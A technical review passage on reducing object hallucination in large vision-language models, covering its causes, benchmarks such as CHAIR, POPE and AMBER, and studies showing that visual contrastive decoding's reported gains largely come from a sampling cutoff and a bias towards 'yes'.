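# Reducing hallucination in large vision-language models: training-free methods, fine-tuning and external verifiers compared

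## How vision-language models hallucinate and how it is measured

A large vision-language model (LVLM) takes an image and a question or instruction, and writes a text reply. It can caption a photograph, count the people in it or read out a sign. LVLMs often mention things that the image does not show, an error that researchers call hallucination. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni et al., 2025) gives a typical example. Given a photograph of a woman painting a wall, the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B described the woman and her roller correctly, then added two other people and a chair that were not there.

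*Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) sorts hallucinations into three kinds. Object hallucination means naming an object that is not in the image. Attribute hallucination means giving a real object the wrong property, such as colour, and relation hallucination means misdescribing how objects relate to one another. Most work on reducing hallucination targets object hallucination, largely because software can check a list of objects.

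The remedies fall into three groups, which act at different stages of producing text from an image. Some change how a trained model generates text, some retrain it, and some add a second model or tool that checks the result.

### From image to text

An LVLM consists of an image encoder, a language model and a connector between them. According to Li, Du and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, developers usually take an existing encoder and language model, train the combination on captioned images until the language model can produce a sensible caption, and then fine-tune it on questions and instructions about particular images.

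*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, the simplest example and the ancestor of the model on which most remedies are first tested. Its encoder, CLIP, was trained to match images with captions. It cuts the image into square patches and turns them into feature vectors. These differ in length from the word embeddings used by the language model, Vicuna, so LLaVA converts each one to the right length by multiplying it by a trained matrix W (a linear projection). The resulting "visual tokens" enter the language model in one sequence with the words of the question. LLaVA-1.5 keeps this design but replaces the matrix with a two-layer network, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes, and its encoder takes images 336 pixels on a side. With patches of 14 pixels, that makes 24 × 24, or 576, visual tokens.

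The main alternative, used in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, is the Q-Former (Querying Transformer), a small transformer with a fixed set of learned query vectors. Each query gathers information from the whole image, and the language model receives only the few dozen resulting vectors. A visual token therefore no longer corresponds to one patch, which affects how well some remedies transfer between models.

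From here on, an LVLM generates text like any other language model, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) writes the probability of the i-th token as p(z_i | s_<i, x), where x is the input and s_<i is all the text generated so far. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

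Suppose that after the words "a woman sitting on a" only two candidates matter, "chair" with a logit of 2.5 and "bench" with 2.0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 62% and 38%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "chair". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it produces "bench" in more than a third of runs. Beam search keeps several partial sentences as it goes and returns the one with the highest overall probability. None of these procedures compares the chosen word with the image. The image affects the choice only through the logits, which also depend on the words already written.

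### Why absent objects get into the text

The oldest explanation for hallucination is the language prior. Some words follow others so regularly that a model can predict them without using the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues tested this explanation in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), using the smaller captioning systems of the time. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which of the two better matched the captioners' mistakes. For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", where the fork was absent, "fork" was the language-only model's top prediction and was not among the image-only model's predictions. When they removed visual components from one captioner step by step, the versions that hallucinated more made errors that agreed with the language-only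 model, while the errors of those that hallucinated less agreed with the image-only model.

Their data also show how one error leads to another. Hallucinated objects came late in the sentence, on average at the sixth of nine words. When the researchers blocked absent objects from the output, the words after the blocked one changed 47.3% of the time. For instance, a false "cat" could lead to a false "chair".

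LVLMs may hallucinate an object because it often co-occurs in the training data with objects that are in the image. Li and colleagues counted which objects four LVLMs hallucinated on COCO, a public collection of annotated everyday photographs from which developers built much of the instruction data. Between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent in COCO. In images that contained a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often accompany one. These are correlations, since nobody retrained a model on rebalanced data to see whether the errors changed. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* also names co-occurrence as a cause, along with the model's uncertainty about a token and the token's position in the text.

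Another explanation for hallucination is weak visual evidence. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the parts of LLaVA separately. They replaced the image with a written list of the objects in it and asked LLaVA's language model yes/no questions about those objects. Its accuracy was between 99.67% and 100%, compared with 85% to 87% for the full 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with the image. CLIP, LLaVA's image encoder, scored 83% to 87% on its own when choosing between a sentence about a present object and one about an absent object. The connector lost little information, since a classifier trained on the features after projection did less than 2% worse than one trained on the features before it. But the projected features were poorly aligned with the embeddings of matching captions, with cosine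 similarities of only 0.03 to 0.06, where 1 would mean the same direction. Jing and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations come from the encoder and the connector's poor alignment, not from the language model.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The language model only had to find a word in a supplied list, which removed the ambiguity that makes a language prior matter. On questions about relations, the 7B language model did slightly worse with a perfect written description (63.2%) than LLaVA did with the image (67.6%). A low cosine similarity does not prove that the language model cannot use the features, and LLaVA-13B beat CLIP at recognising objects (91.33% to 83.33%). More likely, both accounts are right, and the model relies on its language prior when the visual evidence is weak.

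*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for the cause of hallucination inside the network. It tests five LVLMs of different designs using activation patching, which involves copying internal values from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes. In all five, it finds that the responsible components are organised in two pathways. The test covers only yes/no questions about whether an object exists, so it doesn't show whether the same pathways operate in long descriptions.

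The last group of causes comes from the training data. LLaVA learned from about 150,000 synthetic dialogues that a text-only GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions, without access to the images, and some of their details are wrong. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a subtler problem with learning by imitation. People or programs write the example answers without information about what the LVLM's encoder can detect. If an answer mentions a detail that the encoder missed, training rewards the LVLM for stating details it has no evidence for.

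Vision-language models are also biased towards answering "yes". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, asked nine models about objects that were not in the image, and LLaVA-1.5 wrongly confirmed 28.5% of them. They suggest training on more questions whose right answer is "no".

### Three approaches and their borders

This report uses "training-free" narrowly, for methods that change the LVLM's own computation during generation without gradient training or a second model. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri et al., 2026) groups these methods into three families. Contrastive decoding subtracts the logits of a deliberately degraded pass from those of the normal pass. Attention calibration changes how much weight the network gives to visual tokens, and hidden-state modification edits the vectors that pass between layers. All three work with the visual information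 the encoder has already extracted.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Developers train the model either on more faithful answers or on pairs of a better and a worse answer. For pairs, they usually use direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. An external verifier is a separate model or tool, such as an object detector, that checks, guides or rewrites the LVLM's output. Of the three approaches, only external verifiers add a new analysis of the image to each answer.

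The labels in the literature do not match these categories exactly. Compagnoni and colleagues list Woodpecker, which uses other models to correct a finished answer, among the training-free methods. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) likewise includes methods that search for outside evidence or revise a draft against it. These methods are training-free in the sense that they leave the main model's weights unchanged. Detector pipelines nevertheless belong with the external verifiers, because the detector was itself trained, provides information about the image that the LVLM lacks, and adds its own errors and running costs.

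A detector can also be used only during training. CHAIR-DPO, the method of Compagnoni and colleagues, samples two answers from the LVLM and runs a detector on the image. The answer with the smaller share of mentioned objects that the detector doesn't find becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair. The detector isn't needed after training, so this is fine-tuning. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) also combines fine-tuning with verification, but its LVLM, REVERSE, is fine-tuned to check its own output.

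Many steering methods need example data before they can run, which raises a minor question about whether they count as training-free. Huang divides the preparation into four levels: none, statistics from calibration examples, a fitted auxiliary predictor, and retraining of the model. Methods at the first two levels are training-free by any definition. Those at the third train the predictor but leave the LVLM unchanged.

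### CHAIR, and what a caption leaves out

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the most common measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), in their 2018 paper. It comes in two versions, and for both lower is better:

- CHAIR-i = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIR-s = captions with at least one absent object ÷ all captions

The software reduces each noun to the singular and maps synonyms onto COCO's 80 object categories, so that "player" counts as "person". An object counts as present if it appears in either the image's COCO object labels or its human-written captions. Both sources are necessary because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people leave many visible objects out of their captions. Objects outside the 80 categories, such as lamps, don't affect the score even when the model invents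 them.

Suppose a photograph contains eight annotated objects. One caption names five objects, four present and one absent. Its CHAIR-i is 1/5, or 20%, and its recall, the share of annotated objects it names, is 4/8, or 50%. A second caption names two objects, both present. Its CHAIR-i is 0%, and its recall is 2/8, or 25%. The second caption has the better CHAIR-i even though it omits three-quarters of the annotated objects. A method can therefore lower its CHAIR score by saying less, and Fazli and colleagues found that several training-free methods do this. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on the user. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people in which some cared more about correct captions and others about complete ones.

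The CHAIR-i score depends on what the denominator counts. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) gives the right formula but then describes CHAIR-i in words as a proportion "over all golden objects", meaning the annotated ones. Dividing by the number of annotated objects would give the first caption a score of 1/8, or 12.5%, and naming more correct objects would no longer improve the result. Compagnoni and colleagues count each repeated mention separately, so if the first caption named its absent object twice, it would score 2/6, or 33%.

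The a CHAIR score also depends on how captions are averaged. Pooling the two captions gives one absent object among seven mentions, or 14%, while the mean of their separate scores is 10%. According to Compagnoni and colleagues, CHAIR on COCO pools all captions, while AMBER takes the mean of the per-caption scores, so CHAIR figures from the two are not interchangeable.

The usual CHAIR test uses 500 random images from COCO's validation set. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail" and allows up to 512 new tokens. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) has the same token limit and runs both greedy decoding and beam search. Such settings strongly affect the results. When Li and colleagues replaced a request for "a short caption" with one for "a brief description", LLaVA's CHAIR-s rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, as its average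 caption grew from 64 to 91 words. LLaVA also went from slightly better than MultiModal-GPT on CHAIR-i to slightly worse. CHAIR scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same prompt, length limit and decoding method.

### AMBER

The AMBER benchmark has a measure of omission built in. Wang and colleagues chose 1,004 images, avoiding the ones that models were likely to have met in training, and annotated all visible objects, including background such as floors. The prompt is "Describe this image." If R is the set of objects in the response that belong to AMBER's vocabulary, and A is the set of annotated objects, then:

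- CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| / |R|
- Cover = |R ∩ A| / |A|
- Hal = the share of responses whose CHAIR is above zero

Cover is the recall measure from the worked example, and Hal corresponds to CHAIR-s. A fourth score, Cog, is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed in advance as likely to be imagined. LLaVA-1.5 scored 7.8% on CHAIR, 51.0% on Cover and 36.4% on Hal. These scores are the baseline for many of the remedies.

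Hal penalizes full descriptions because a single error counts the whole response as hallucinated. GPT-4V, the strongest model in the 2023 test, had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) and named far more of each scene (Cover 67.1% against 49.4%), but its Hal was worse (30.7% against 23.6%).

### Yes/no tests: POPE and MME

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid CHAIR's dependence on prompts and caption length. POPE has six questions per image, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", three about present objects and three about absent ones. The random setting draws the absent objects at random, the popular setting uses the most frequent objects in the dataset, and the adversarial setting uses those that most often occur with the objects in the image. The adversarial questions are the hardest, as expected if co-occurrence drives hallucination.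 InstructBLIP's F1 score fell from 89.3 on random questions to 83.5 on popular and 78.5 on adversarial ones.

F1 combines precision (how many of the "yes" answers are right) with recall (how many of the present objects get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7, so a model can score in the high sixties without distinguishing present objects from absent ones. A model that nearly always answers "yes" will also get nearly the same F1 however the question is worded, which weakens one argument for POPE. Li and colleagues call the benchmark stable because LLaVA's F1 hardly changed across four wordings of the question, with a standard deviation of 0.78 against 3.22 for CHAIR-i, but the original LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time in their tests.

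Researchers dispute whether a model's yes/no answers predict what it writes in a description. Li and colleagues found close agreement, with only five of the 1,445 objects for which MiniGPT-4 answered "no" appearing in its captions. Sun and colleagues report that answers and descriptions sometimes disagree.

The meaning of a POPE score also varies between papers. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the full set, with 500 images from each of three datasets and 27,000 questions in all. *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (November 2026) uses only COCO images and averages accuracy and F1 over the three settings.

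MME-Hallucination asks yes/no questions about the number, position and colour of objects as well as their existence. It has one subtask for each, taken from the 14 in MME, a general benchmark for which Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote all the questions by hand. Each image has two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The score for a subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both answers correct, so the maximum is 200 per subtask and 800 in total. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50 on a subtask.

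### MMHal-Bench

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench to test models on open-ended questions like those users ask. It has 96 questions, one for each combination of eight question types and twelve object topics. The types include counting, comparison, spatial relations and questions about things not in the image. The researchers kept questions on which the original 13B LLaVA hallucinated, so the set is deliberately hard, especially for related models.

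GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6. The version that Sun and colleagues used could not take images as input, so it received the names of the objects in the image and a human-written reference answer. In a check on two models, its verdicts on whether an answer contained a hallucination matched human judgment in 94% of cases. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so a few changed verdicts can reverse the ranking of two methods. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can also score well, and advise using the benchmark together with a test of general helpfulness.

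## Visual contrastive decoding and the tests of why it scores well

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD) in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. This training-free method runs the LVLM twice per token, once with the image and once with a noisy copy of it, and subtracts the second set of logits from a scaled-up version of the first. VCD scored clearly higher than ordinary sampling on POPE, and other researchers have built many variants. Later studies traced most of the gain to causes other than the contrast between the two sets of logits.

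The method rests on the language-prior explanation of hallucination. If noise hides the picture, whatever the model still predicts must come from patterns it learned about text and about which objects appear together. Subtracting those predictions should leave what depends on the image. Leng and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a black banana among other fruit. As they added noise, "black" became less probable, and yellow and green, the usual banana colours, overtook it. With noisy images, the models also hallucinated more objects that are common in COCO or often appear beside a dining table.

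### The two passes and the cutoff

VCD first adds Gaussian noise to the image in many small steps. Each step shrinks the pixel values by a factor of √(1 − γ) and adds random noise with variance γ, which Leng and colleagues set to 0.1. The LVLM then processes the clear image v and the noisy image v′ separately, with the same question x and the same text so far. Each candidate token y thus gets two logits, which VCD combines:

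VCD logit(y) = (1 + a) × logit(y | v, x) − a × logit(y | v′, x)

The constant a sets the strength of the contrast, and the paper uses a = 1. The formula takes the normal logit and adds the amount by which noise lowers it, multiplied by a. If a token depends on the image, its logit falls a lot when the image degrades, so the formula adds a large amount to it.

In the earlier example, "a woman sitting on a", "chair" had a logit of 2.5 and "bench" 2.0. If the woman is in fact on a bench, adding noise to the image might barely change the logit for "chair", to 2.4, because "chair" usually follows these words, but lower "bench" to 1.0. VCD then gives "chair" 2 × 2.5 − 2.4 = 2.6 and "bench" 2 × 2.0 − 1.0 = 3.0. The probability of "bench" rises from 38% to 60%, and greedy decoding now picks it.

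Whether VCD corrects a mistake depends on which word's score the noise lowers more. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that the contrast changes the gap between two tokens by *a* times the difference between their drops. If noise lowers "chair" and "bench" equally, VCD leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If it lowers "chair" more, VCD makes the mistaken answer "chair" more likely.

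Subtraction can also promote absurd words, because the noisy pass still follows grammar and common sense, and VCD penalizes everything that pass predicts. Suppose "cloud" has a logit of −5 with the clear image and −12 with the noisy one. VCD gives it 2 × (−5) + 12 = 2, which raises its probability from 0.03% to 18%. To prevent this, VCD uses a cutoff called the adaptive plausibility constraint, which keeps a token only if its probability in the normal pass is at least b times that of the most probable token. With the paper's b = 0.1, the threshold in this example is a tenth of 62%, or 6.2%, so "cloud" is removed.

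*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta et al., 2026) describes two widely used methods related to VCD that build the second pass differently. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image unchanged and adds a misleading role description before the question, which is meant to weaken the link between text and image. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps both the image and the question unchanged, but ranks the visual tokens by the attention they receive in the language model's early layers and runs the remaining layers of the second pass with only the least attended ones. Both methods use the same cutoff as VCD.

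### The original results

Leng and colleagues reported gains on POPE of up to 5.8 points in accuracy and 7.4 points in F1. Qwen-VL, an open LVLM from Alibaba, achieved both on popular questions about images from GQA, one of POPE's three image sources along with COCO and A-OKVQA. On COCO, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 83.29% to 87.73% on random questions and from 78.96% to 80.88% on adversarial ones. On the four hallucination subtasks of MME, InstructBLIP improved from 380 to 448 points out of 800 and LLaVA-1.5 from 565 to 605. When GPT-4V graded open-ended descriptions out of 10, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 3.23 to 4.15 for accuracy and from 3.54 to 3.85 for detail.

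In all these comparisons, the baseline sampled directly from the model's full distribution, as Leng and colleagues state. VCD also sampled, but from its modified distribution and with a cutoff. The baseline had no cutoff, so the comparisons changed two things at once.

On POPE's adversarial COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 was more accurate with VCD but also hallucinated more, in the ordinary sense of the word. Its recall rose from 72.75% to 83.29%, while its precision fell from 83.06% to 79.45%. Since half the questions concern absent objects, these figures imply that the model wrongly confirmed about 15% of absent objects without VCD and about 22% with it. Accuracy still rose because the model recognised more of the objects that were present. InstructBLIP's recall hardly moved on the same questions, and its wrong confirmations fell from about 27% to 20%.

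### What the cutoff does to sampling

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, separated the effect of the cutoff from that of the contrast. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B is asked "Is there a cell phone in the image?" about an image without one. It gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so greedy decoding always answers "No", while sampling answers wrongly 8.8% of the time. With b = 0.1, the cutoff is a tenth of 91.2%, or 9.12%. This removes "Yes" and leaves "No" with a probability of 100%. Sampling now gives the same answer as greedy decoding on this question, without any use of the noisy image.

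On a yes/no question, b = 0.1 removes the less likely answer when its probability is under one eleventh, or about 9.1%. Otherwise both answers remain, so at 80% to 20%, sampling still picks the less likely answer one time in five. The cutoff therefore closes only part of the accuracy gap between sampling and greedy decoding. On COCO's random questions, Yin and colleagues measured 83.6% accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B with sampling, 85.4% with sampling plus the cutoff, and 87.1% with greedy decoding.

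They ran the same comparison on GQA images with two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and with Qwen-VL. The cutoff alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, and full VCD raised it by 1.3 to 2.8. On average across the nine combinations of model and question type, the cutoff produced 1.4 of VCD's 2.0 points, which is most of the gain but less than the "nearly all" that Yin and colleagues claim.

Sampling is a weak baseline for questions about images. Such questions usually have one right answer, so drawing a less probable one seldom helps. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with six sampling methods on three benchmarks and three models, at three temperatures (settings for how random the draw is). Greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than the spread between runs in 24 of the 27 combinations. On questions about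 charts, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answered 83.12% correctly with greedy decoding and 76.14% with plain sampling at the standard temperature of 1. A method that merely makes sampling less random will therefore look like an improvement on such tests.

### A push towards "yes"

Greedy decoding removes the cutoff's advantage because the cutoff never removes the most probable token. When Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding for both the baseline and the contrastive methods, VCD raised scores on some parts of POPE and lowered them on others. The effect varied with how often the model already answered "yes", which is the correct answer to half of POPE's questions.

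To test whether a push towards "yes" could explain the gains, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods unrelated to the image. The first adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The second changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the model gives "Yes" and "No" similar probabilities. The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the share of "yes" answers in brackets.

| Method | COCO random | COCO adversarial | GQA adversarial |
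|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% (39.2%) | 83.6% (42.6%) | 80.9% (54.0%) |
| VCD | 88.6% (46.4%) | 81.9% (53.1%) | 78.0% (63.3%) |
| SID | 87.9% (42.4%) | 82.3% (47.9%) | 79.9% (57.8%) |
| Sham: added prompt | 87.6% (40.2%) | 83.7% (44.0%) | 80.5% (55.9%) |
| Sham: close calls become "Yes" | 89.6% (44.2%) | 83.6% (50.1%) | 76.4% (65.9%) |

LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" too rarely on COCO's random questions, so any method that makes it answer "yes" more often corrects some of the cases where it missed an object. On GQA's adversarial questions it already answers "yes" too often, so the same change makes it confirm more objects that aren't there. The sham method that reverses close yes-or-no decisions beats VCD on the COCO questions but does even worse than VCD on the GQA questions.

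Across all nine combinations of image source and question type, VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on two and lowered it on seven, with an average loss of 1.5 points. The 13B model also gained on two and lost on seven. Qwen-VL gained on all three COCO sets, where it answered "yes" to only 38% to 40% of the questions.

Leng and colleagues expected noise to make the model hallucinate, which on POPE would mean more false "yes" answers. Yin and colleagues found that the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of COCO's random questions with the noisy image, down from 39.2% with the clear one. The noise hid objects, so the model reported that they were absent. VCD subtracts this noisy pass, which leans towards "No", and so moves the final answer towards "Yes". In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly counts four uncut fruits in an image. As noise is added, the count falls to three,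 two and then zero. The noisy passes don't reproduce the original error, and VCD still answers four.

Leng and colleagues also found that POPE performance falls as noise increases, and took this as evidence that noise causes hallucination. But missed objects lower the score too, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model hallucinates more. Noise does seem to cause hallucination in open descriptions. Jo, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, gave LLaVA-1.5 increasingly noisy images to caption, and its CHAIR-i rose from 12.1% to 33.1%. A model that has to write a paragraph about a barely visible image fills in plausible objects, but it can answer no when asked about one particular object.

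The sham methods show that higher POPE accuracy is not evidence of better use of the image. VCD's contrast could still contain a real correction mixed in with the push. Testing for that requires looking at individual questions.

### Searching for a hallucination signal

Bendre and colleagues ran this test on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. For each question, they measured how far the contrast moved the margin, which is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". They then looked only at questions the model had answered "yes". In the VCD run, 3,453 of these answers were right and 257 were hallucinations. A useful correction would lower the margin for the hallucinations and leave it unchanged for the right answers.

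The main measure, the selectivity AUC, is the probability that the contrast pushes a randomly chosen hallucinated "yes" further away from "yes" than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 means the push is unrelated to hallucination, and 1 means perfect separation. VCD scored 0.523 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55). On average, it moved the margin towards "yes" by 3.32 for hallucinated answers and 3.60 for correct ones. It strengthened 96.5% of the hallucinations.

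A null result like this could also come from an insensitive test. To check for this, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial correction from a simple classifier, trained on the model's internal values to predict whether the object is present. The correction suppresses "yes" when the object is probably absent, and it scored an AUC of 0.885 on the test. When they mixed progressively weaker versions of it into VCD's own adjustment, the test could still detect a useful component 1/24 the size of the average VCD adjustment.

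The model does contain the information needed for a good correction. Among classifiers trained on the values after each of the 32 layers, the one at layer 8 could already identify the object's presence well, with an AUC of 0.958. Bendre and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the values after an earlier layer, to find the answer the model would give if it stopped there. VCD's effect on hallucinated answers stayed near zero for the first twelve layers, peaked at layer 19, long after the model had encoded whether the object was there, and then mostly faded. Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that this timing proves little by itself, since a late adjustment could still draw on earlier information. Their simpler explanation is that the contrast misses the information about the object because the degraded pass retains much of it, so subtraction cancels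 it.

In their most telling control, Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's contrast with a single constant. They added it to the margin of all 9,000 questions and tried many values. If VCD's adjustments contain information about each image, giving every question the same adjustment should lower accuracy.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE (COCO) | Accuracy with the method | Accuracy with its average adjustment on every question |
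|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| ICD | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.89% | 86.43% |

Unadjusted greedy decoding scored 85.49%, and the best constant, 0.84, scored 86.86%. Choosing the constant on the same questions used for scoring favours it a little, but a single number can't overfit 9,000 questions much. In the right-hand column, which involves no such choice, replacing VCD's individual adjustments with their average improved accuracy by 1.4 points, so the variation between images was lowering accuracy.

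The case against the other two methods is weaker. ICD had a selectivity AUC of 0.639 and SID 0.691, both clearly above chance. ICD's average effects on hallucinated and correct answers differed by only 0.11, too little to change many answers when the median margin was 3.16. SID distinguishes between them somewhat, but it moved both towards "yes", hallucinated answers by 1.61 and correct ones by 3.11, and using its average adjustment alone works better.

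This layer-by-layer work covers one 7B model on one yes/no benchmark. Bendre and colleagues cite computing costs as the reason and leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

### Captions and the greedy-decoding control

Yes/no questions are a poor test of a method meant for descriptions, where language priors can have more influence. Bendre and colleagues therefore also generated captions for 500 COCO images with LLaVA-1.5-7B and two newer open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They compared the contrastive methods with plain sampling, sampling with the cutoff but no contrast, and greedy decoding. The figures are CHAIR-s scores, the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object.

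| Method (b = 0.1 where the cutoff applies) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest hallucination rate on all three models and needs only one pass. VCD was slightly better than sampling on LLaVA-1.5, clearly better on Qwen2.5-VL and level with it on InternVL3. On every model, adding the contrast to VCD's cutoff increased hallucination compared with using the cutoff alone, by 3.8 to 5.3 points.

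Yin and colleagues found the same order in a separate test of VCD. Under greedy decoding, VCD raised CHAIR-s from 21.6% to 25.4% and lowered the MME perception score from 1,475 to 1,390. Under sampling, CHAIR-s was 23.2% for the baseline, 22.4% for the cutoff alone and 25.8% for VCD. Their CHAIR-s rates are less than half the LLaVA-1.5 rates in the table, so only the order of the methods is comparable.

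For long captions at the usual b = 0.1, the cutoff makes sampling only slightly more like greedy decoding, although both studies describe the two as close. Bendre and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of tokens in two answers, where 1 means identical sets. Without the cutoff, sampled answers from LLaVA-1.5 had an overlap of 0.34 with greedy ones. The overlap rose to 0.41 at b = 0.1 and reached 0.97 only at b = 1, where only the top token survives. The cutoff probably helps mostly by removing very unlikely words, any of which could lead to errors in the rest of the caption.

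Bendre and colleagues also replaced VCD's adjustments with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and kept the cutoff. CHAIR-s on LLaVA-1.5 was 51.4% with the random numbers, 57.2% with real VCD and 53.4% with the cutoff alone. The random numbers therefore made little difference, whereas VCD's adjustments of similar size made the captions worse. For SID, the random version scored 51.5% and the real one 51.8%.

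They looked for the reason in how VCD changed the logits of individual object words. In finished LLaVA-1.5 captions, VCD had raised the logits of 66.5% of hallucinated object words and 61.1% of real ones. These figures are somewhat biased, since a word may be in the caption because VCD raised its logit. A fairer sample is the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, whether or not the model chose them. Among those, VCD raised the logits of 49.7% of hallucinated object words and 53.3% of real ones, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

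SID again looks different. Among the top ten candidates on LLaVA-1.5, it raised real objects by 0.505 on average and lowered hallucinated ones by 0.193. On the other two models it raised both kinds, but it raised real objects by more (0.565 against 0.225 on Qwen2.5-VL, and 1.084 against 0.428 on InternVL3). Bendre and colleagues count raising both kinds as a failure to distinguish them, although only relative differences between tokens affect which one the model picks. These averages pool candidates from different points in the captions, so they don't directly test competing words. They suggest that a well-chosen second pass can carry some information about what is in the image, even though SID never beat greedy decoding in the captioning test.

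### Why contrastive methods differ

*CONCOR* is a benchmark built to measure that information directly. Chen and colleagues first confirmed that existing scores mix several effects. Turning on the cutoff without changing the contrast lowered CHAIR scores for all four contrastive methods they tried. They also found that contrastive methods make captions more descriptive, which can cause hallucination later in the caption. When they had a model continue a neutral opening, 20.00% of the continuations mentioned an object absent from the image. The share rose to 31.67% when the opening had extra adjectives but no extra objects.

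In their POPE results, VCD and SID made the model answer "yes" more often whether or not the object was present. VCD raised the share of present objects that the model confirmed from 74.36% to 76.64%, but it also raised false confirmations of absent ones from 8.11% to 10.36%. ICD lowered both rates. Only AvisC, which builds its second pass by manipulating visual tokens according to attention, improved both, with the model confirming 76.02% of present objects and 7.04% of absent ones. SID still had higher overall accuracy than AvisC, 84.70% against 84.49%, so ranking the two by accuracy alone would favor the one that hallucinated more.

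Less random sampling can also improve both rates at once, so Chen and colleagues designed a test without sampling. They took 2,000 COCO images and wrote a question for each image with five candidate objects, some present and some absent. The absent objects included some that often appear in similar scenes and some that rarely do. They recorded how far each candidate's logit dropped in the degraded pass, before applying any cutoff, and subtracted the average drop for absent objects from the average drop for present ones. A positive difference means that the contrast favours objects that are present.

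By this measure, some methods consistently favour objects that are in the image, while others make large corrections that are often wrong. This explains why increasing the contrast strength a improves some methods and damages others. The critical studies are therefore strong evidence against VCD, but weaker evidence against contrastive decoding in general.

### Newer methods and their baselines

Two methods from January 2026 have much larger reported gains than VCD. The first, *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026), was designed to address a weakness of earlier contrastive methods. As a caption grows, the model relies more on the text it has already written and less on the image, so removing the image changes the prediction very little. A contrast with an image-free pass therefore has almost nothing to subtract late in the caption, where hallucinations are most common.

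CRoPS uses two degraded passes. One keeps all the text but only the least attended visual tokens, as in SID. The other removes the whole image along with the most attended words of the prompt and the caption so far, so that it continues to differ from the normal pass late in the text. The method subtracts both, working with log-probabilities instead of logits:

log p = (1 + a₁ + a₂) × log p(normal) − a₁ × log p(fewer visual tokens) − a₂ × log p(no image, less text)

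Here a₁ stays at 1, while a₂ grows with the token position t as e^(0.02t) − 1. The value of a₂ is zero at the start, about 1 at the 35th token and over 6 at the 100th. CRoPS also keeps a plausibility cutoff.

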